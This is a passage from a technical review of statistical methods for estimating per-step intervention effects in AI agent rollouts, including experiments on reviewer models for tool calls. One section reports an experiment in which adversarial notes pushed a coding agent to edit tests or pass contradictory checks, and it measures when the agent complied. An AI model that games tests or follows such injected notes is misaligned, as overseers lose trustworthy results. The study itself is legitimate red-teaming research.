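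How much an error in a sparse phase's blip matters depends on the policy. Suppose 100 of 2,000 rollouts reach the last phase, with one call each, half of those calls are reviewed, and the estimated blip there is off by 10 points. The estimated value of "never review" changes by only 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 points, because few rollouts received a review there. The estimated gain of "review only in the last phase" over "never review" changes by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If a review there really adds 10 points, the true gain is also 0.5 points, so the estimate could be zero or twice the true gain.

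Sharing coefficients between phases makes the estimates more stable. The phone-assistant model has 45 coefficients, with one for each of 33 tools, nine for the history and variant of the task, and a separate baseline for each of three phases. Fitting every coefficient separately in each phase would require 129. However, sharing requires assuming that reviewing a message search instead of a reminder makes the same difference early and late in the task.

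Sawarni and colleagues chose this structure after inspecting diagnostics for sparse coefficients in the same data, and they note that their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from that choice. Even a good-faith choice makes the intervals too narrow if a different sample would have led to a different model. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the features on a pilot or a random half of the tasks, and estimating the policy values on the rest. Lewis and Syrgkanis also provide a method that automatically selects features from a large set of candidates, but it assumes that the true blip depends on only a few of them.

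The formula can also hide a violation of positivity. If every refund above 500 dollars gets a review, the model still gives a blip for large refunds, but it extrapolates that blip from smaller ones.

### Doubly robust evaluation and running the policy

Reinforcement-learning researchers often use doubly robust off-policy evaluation, which Jiang and Li introduced for sequential decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their argument, according to *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), was that importance sampling is unbiased but can have high variance. For a single final outcome, their estimator starts with $V_{T+1}=Y$ and works backwards through

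$$V_t=\hat V(H_t)+\frac{1\{A_t=\pi(H_t)\}}{P(A_t\mid H_t)}\big\{V_{t+1}-\hat Q(H_t,A_t)\big\}$$

Here $\hat V(H_t)$ is the predicted outcome if the policy applies from $t$ onwards, and $\hat Q(H_t,A_t)$ is the same prediction given the assignment the coin produced. The average of $V_1$ over all rollouts estimates the policy's value. With two decision points, $V_1$ is the AIPW score for a window of two from the section on short sequences.

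The method needs no formula for the blip. Like AIPW for a single intervention, it still works when the predictions are wrong if the assignment probabilities are correct, as *Evaluating (weighted) dynamic treatment effects by double machine learning* (2020) explains. But it still multiplies the weights together along the rollout. The predictions only shrink the quantities being weighted, and they cannot remove the chance variation after the last decision.

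The next table gives approximate standard errors for the estimated value of "never review" when 70% of rollouts succeed and a fair coin decides whether each review happens. The doubly robust figures assume that 0.15 of the outcome's variance of 0.21 arises after the last decision point. The SNMM figures assume that the effects are small and additive, as in the model.

| Method | Three decision points | Ten decision points |
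|---|---|---|
| Weighting, 2,280 logged rollouts | 2.7 points | 31 points |
| Doubly robust, same rollouts | at least 2.3 points | at least 26 points |
| SNMM, same rollouts | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Running the policy, 500 new rollouts | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Under these assumptions, the variance of the SNMM estimate is proportional to $1+T$ for $T$ decision points, while the variance of the weighted estimate is proportional to $2^T$. This improvement comes from assuming that the effects add up, and it shrinks as the analyst adds features that let reviews interact. In the two-call example with a separate blip for each situation, the SNMM estimate of "never review" has the same variance as the average over the unreviewed rollouts.

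For rollouts with three or four decision points, doubly robust evaluation is the better choice because it loses little precision and avoids the risk of a wrong blip model. It also suits policies that rarely differ from the experiment's rule, since their weights stay small even over long rollouts.

Running the policy requires neither weights nor a blip model, and its precision doesn't depend on the number of decision points. It is the best method when the shop has one or two candidate rules and can easily generate rollouts in a simulator. But each additional rule needs its own rollouts. Comparing 49 rules with "never review" at 500 rollouts each would take 25,000 rollouts, and if these involved live customers, each bad rule would cause real failures.

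An SNMM is most useful when rollouts are long and there are many candidate rules. The analyst can estimate every rule's gain from the existing log, then run only the few most promising rules, as Sawarni and colleagues did with nine policies to check their estimates. The new rollouts should include some without reviews, because comparing the new success rate with an older baseline would mix the policy's effect with any change in the agent, the reviewer or the tasks.

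## Results from the first randomised experiments on agents

Sawarni and colleagues tried the per-step design on three benchmarks, each with its own tasks, simulated environment and scoring rule. Two of the experiments measured whether reviewing tool calls helps an agent. In the coding experiment, the researchers inserted misleading notes, as an attacker would, to measure when they do the most harm. In all three, they flipped a fair coin at every eligible decision point to decide whether to intervene.

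| | Customer support | Phone assistant | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $\tau$-bench Retail | ToolSandbox | ImpossibleBench |
| Agents | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.5 Flash |
| Intervention | Review by GPT-6 Luna | Review by GPT-6 Luna | Adversarial note |
| Control | Run the call directly | Run the call directly | Neutral note |
| Final outcome | Task success | Similarity score | Detected rule violation |
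| Tasks | 114 originals and 114 variants | 129 scenarios, 8 versions each | 103 problems, 2 versions each |
| Rollouts of each version | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Rollouts analysed | 2,280 per agent | 3,096 per agent | 1,218 |

The agents were small models that did little or no reasoning before each action, while the reviewer ran at high reasoning effort. The review effects therefore apply to a weak agent whose reviewer reasons much longer about each call.

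### Reviewing a customer-support agent

The agent handled requests about orders and accounts from customers simulated by another language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The reviewer received the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call. It was told to check the customer's identity, the details of the call, the evidence for it and any confirmation the policy requires.

For GPT-5 nano, the estimated effect of a review on task success was positive for reads, which look something up, and for writes, which change the database. Among the reads, the estimates were positive for identifying the customer and fetching order details, but the interval for catalogue searches included zero. Among individual tools, the intervals for cancelling an order and changing its items were above zero, but the interval for changing the payment included zero. The paper presents these estimates only as charts, without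 numerical values.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reads was close to zero, but the interval for one kind of read, fetching the customer's account details, was entirely above zero. Reviews can help at particular steps even when their average effect over a broad group is small, as Sawarni and colleagues point out, but a search through many narrow groups can also produce a positive result by chance. If reviews had no effect on any of the 16 tools and the estimates were independent, at least one interval would lie entirely above zero in about a third of experiments. This concern applies less to the positive results for GPT-5 nano's reads and writes because those are the two broadest groups.

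### Reviewing a phone assistant

ToolSandbox simulates a phone with contacts, messages, reminders and settings. Some versions of a scenario offered the agent extra tools, and others scrambled the tools' names or descriptions. The reviewer could see the conversation and the public rules for using the tools, but not the hidden state of the phone. The reviewer could approve the agent's proposed calls or replace them with one call or one message to the user. The benchmark gives partial credit for meeting a task's requirements and a score of zero if the agent triggers a failure condition.

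For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the category "time and calculations" raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

The timestamp tool was one of 49 overlapping groups, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons would widen the confidence interval for its effect to about −2.7 to 16.5 points, which includes zero. Sawarni and colleagues therefore call the tool a candidate for targeted review. A second experiment of the same size would also be too small to settle whether the tool has an effect. It would have a 66% chance of finding a significant effect if the true effect is 6.9 points, and a 22% chance if the true effect is half as large. A better follow-up would use many new scenarios that require timestamps.

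The estimated effects also differed between the two agents. Claude Haiku 5.5 never proposed the tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, so the experiment could not estimate the effect of reviewing it for that agent.

### Adversarial notes to a coding agent

In the coding experiment, the agent had up to six attempts at each problem. It could submit code or report that the tests were inconsistent, but its instructions prohibited editing them. Half of the planned rollouts used contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. After each of the first five failed submissions, the agent received either a neutral note or an adversarial one that encouraged it to break the rules. Its instructions stated that notes could not override them. A rollout counted as a violation if the agent edited a test or passed the contradictory check.

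| Situation when the note arrives | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt, with one left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests pass | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests pass | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude from these figures that adversarial notes sway the agent more when it has few attempts left or only a few failing tests. The evidence is stronger for the failing tests. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference between 5.7 and 0.3 points has an interval of about 1.4 to 9.4. The difference between the fifth and the first failure is 6.1 points, but its interval runs from about −1 to 13, so the data are compatible with no difference.

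Even if the difference between early and late notes is real, time pressure may not be the cause. Rollouts that reach a fifth failure are probably more likely to have contradictory tests, and those tests may be why the notes are effective.

The first note is also followed by up to four randomised notes, while the fifth is followed by none. Later notes shrink the measured effect of the first, because some agents that received a neutral note first will break the rules after a later adversarial one. But this explains little of the gap. If each adversarial note caused a violation with probability 9.4% and nothing else caused violations, the first note would still have an effect of about 7.8 percentage points. An experimenter could isolate time pressure by randomly giving agents two or six attempts, telling them how many they have, and comparing the effect of a note after the first failure between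 the two groups.

The policy "send a note only to agents that have already received an adversarial one" has zero gain because it never sends a first note. The experiment assigned first notes by coin toss, so the blip of a further note can still be nonzero. To find out whether repeated notes do more harm than one, an analyst can compare "send a note after the first failure only" with "send a note after every failure".

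### The check of nine review policies

Estimates of policy gains depend on the blip model, so Sawarni and colleagues compared some of them with direct measurements. They ran nine policies with GPT-5 nano in the customer-support environment. Each policy reviewed every call of one kind, such as fetching order details, and ran all other calls directly. Seven policies covered families of reads and writes, one calculations, and one handoffs to a human.

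The direct estimates used 456 new rollouts per policy, equivalent to two for each of the 228 tasks. The model's estimates came from the original 2,280 randomised rollouts. Both methods estimated a positive gain for all nine policies, and their intervals overlapped every time. For eight of the nine policies, the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval. The paper concludes that the model can estimate policy gains accurately with much less computing.

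An overlap between the confidence intervals for the model's estimate and the measured effect is weak evidence that the model is accurate. At a success rate of about 70%, the difference between two sets of 456 rollouts each has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the model's estimate has the same standard error, the 95% intervals overlap unless the estimates are almost 12 points apart, even though a gap of 8.3 points would already be statistically significant.

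The share of direct estimates that fall inside the model's intervals is more informative. The next table assumes that both methods have standard errors of 3 points, that the comparisons are independent, and that the model is wrong by the same amount for every policy.

| Error in the model's estimates | Chance that all nine pairs of intervals overlap | Chance that at least eight direct estimates fall inside |
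|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 55% |
| 3 points | 84% | 26% |
| 5 points | 60% | 5% |
| 10 points | 2% | below 0.1% |

The check therefore gives good evidence against errors of 10 points and some evidence against errors of 5, but it could easily miss an error of 3. Such an error would matter if the gain were only a few points, or if a shop had to choose between two policies with similar gains.

The real check is probably weaker than the table suggests, because the nine comparisons are unlikely to be independent. If they all used the same rollouts without reviews as their baseline, an unusually poor result in those rollouts would inflate all nine direct gains, so the nine positive signs would not be separate confirmations. Comparing the policies with one another would avoid the shared baseline and also show whether the model ranks them correctly.

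The check also covers only one agent in one environment, and only policies that review a single kind of call. The blip models for the other two experiments have a different structure, so good results in customer support don't show that those models are right.

Running the nine policies took 4,104 rollouts, excluding the baseline, while the randomised experiment took 2,280. The experiment can also provide estimates for other policies.

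### Limits of the experiments

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are relatively small and that frontier models may already have saturated the benchmarks. Stronger agents might benefit less from reviews, or might fail in new ways that reviews could catch. The paper recommends testing stronger agents on harder tasks with more consequential decisions.

The paper also acknowledges that its intervals make no allowance for multiple comparisons, and that its estimates of policy gains require a correct blip model with hand-chosen features. Some of these features are crude. In the customer-support model, a customer is treated as having confirmed a request if any earlier message contains "yes", "confirm", "go ahead" or "proceed", so "yes, that's my email" would count as confirming a later cancellation. If reviews help mainly when a confirmation is missing, this feature could hide much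 of the difference. The AIPW estimates don't have this problem. The paper suggests choosing features by how well they perform on held-out data, or asking a language model to propose them.

The paper doesn't list the remaining limits, which are inferred from its design. One is that a single language model, with its randomness setting at zero, played all the customers. Real customers don't always answer questions, so reviews that lead to a question may help less with them.

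Another limitation is that GPT-6 Luna did all the reviews. If it misreads dates, for example, timestamp calls could look like a poor target for review. Randomly assigning one of two models to each review would show whether the same groups of calls benefit under both.

The experiments also don't show that reviewing is the best use of the extra computation. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the total effect of adding a component to an agent from its effect under a fixed budget. The paper covers studies of tools and of skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can load. One of these studies, by Hajimiri and colleagues, found that the gains from an added component can disappear when the plain agent gets more steps within a comparable budget. The gains from reviews could also disappear if GPT-5 nano had more time to reason, or if GPT-6 Luna did the whole task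 itself.

Finally, the confidence intervals do not account for repeated tasks, an omission that matters most for rare tools. The 3,096 phone-assistant rollouts per agent come from 129 scenarios with 24 rollouts each, and the coding rollouts come from 103 problems with up to 12 each. If the timestamp tool appeared in only ten scenarios, and the true effect of reviewing it varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, generalising to new scenarios would raise the standard error from 2.9 to about 4.3 points. The interval would then run from −1.5 to 15.3, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

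### Other experiments with randomness inside a rollout

A search found no other experiment that repeatedly randomises interventions within agent rollouts and estimates their individual effects, and no published reply to Sawarni and colleagues. The trial by Louie and colleagues involves an AI tool, but it randomised what human students did after using the tool.

The closest design is an experiment by SWE-bench (2025), the group behind a software-repair benchmark. At every step, a simple coding agent picked at random between the language models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On 50 tasks, the mixture solved 39, GPT-5 alone solved 32, and Sonnet 4 alone solved 33.

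If the effects of the model choices at each step added up, the random mixture would solve about 32.5 tasks, halfway between the two models' scores. Its higher score suggests that the models complement each other, for instance because one detects the other's mistakes. With 50 tasks, the mixture's score has a standard error of about three tasks, so this result alone could be partly luck. A larger test, in which the models took turns in a fixed order, solved 333 of 500 tasks, again more than either model alone. The other pairs showed no such benefit. For example, GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the 50 tasks, between their separate scores of 32 and 29.

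SWE-bench compared only total scores. If the logs record which model acted at each step, an analyst could also estimate the effect of using GPT-5 for a single step, with the models for later steps still chosen at random. Unlike in the review experiments, the groups could not depend on the proposed action, because the harness picks the model before an action is proposed.

*On-policy expert corrections*, a method for producing training examples, also use randomness within a rollout. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a weaker "student" model starts the task, and a stronger "expert" takes over at a randomly drawn step. An analyst who kept every rollout, including the failures, could use the drawn steps to measure how late the expert can take over and still complete the task. But because the expert stays in control until the end, the data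 can't be used to estimate the effect of a single expert step after which the student continues.

Other experiments deliver an intervention partway through a rollout but appear to assign it only once per run. *Beyond End-to-End Success*, the study of security agents with targeted and placebo messages, records separately whether a run reaches the point where the message is due and whether the harness delivers it. Its main outcome is whether the agent reaches the next checkpoint that the message should help it reach. The study also repeats a Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same task, messages and statistical test, to see whether the effect carries over. A similar repetition would show whether the review effects for GPT-5 nano hold for its successors. Arena draws its configuration once per session, but its sessions involve real users, 128,244 of them in a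 single week.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses the agent's own randomness as a natural experiment instead of assigning an intervention. It compares runs of the same model on the same task to test whether leaving the usual sequence of tool calls causes failure. The argument is that the random seed is unrelated to whether a given sequence would succeed. This is plausible, but the seed determines everything the agent does, not just whether it leaves the usual sequence. For example, a seed that makes the agent misread the task could cause both the unusual tool calls and the failure.

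As a check, the study looks at 308 runs that began with the less common first tool call. They succeeded 51.3% of the time (interval 45.6% to 57.0%), so the first call doesn't predict the outcome. This doesn't rule out a misreading that affects later calls.

In a study by Cho and Park, which Zhang discusses, agents succeeded more often in runs where they retrieved a skill than in runs where they didn't. But on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than in paired runs with skills switched off. The first comparison is misleading because the two groups of tasks differed substantially in difficulty. Pairing doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still selects tasks by what the agent happened to do in one of the two runs. A harness could instead decide at random whether to supply a skill each time the agent asks for one.
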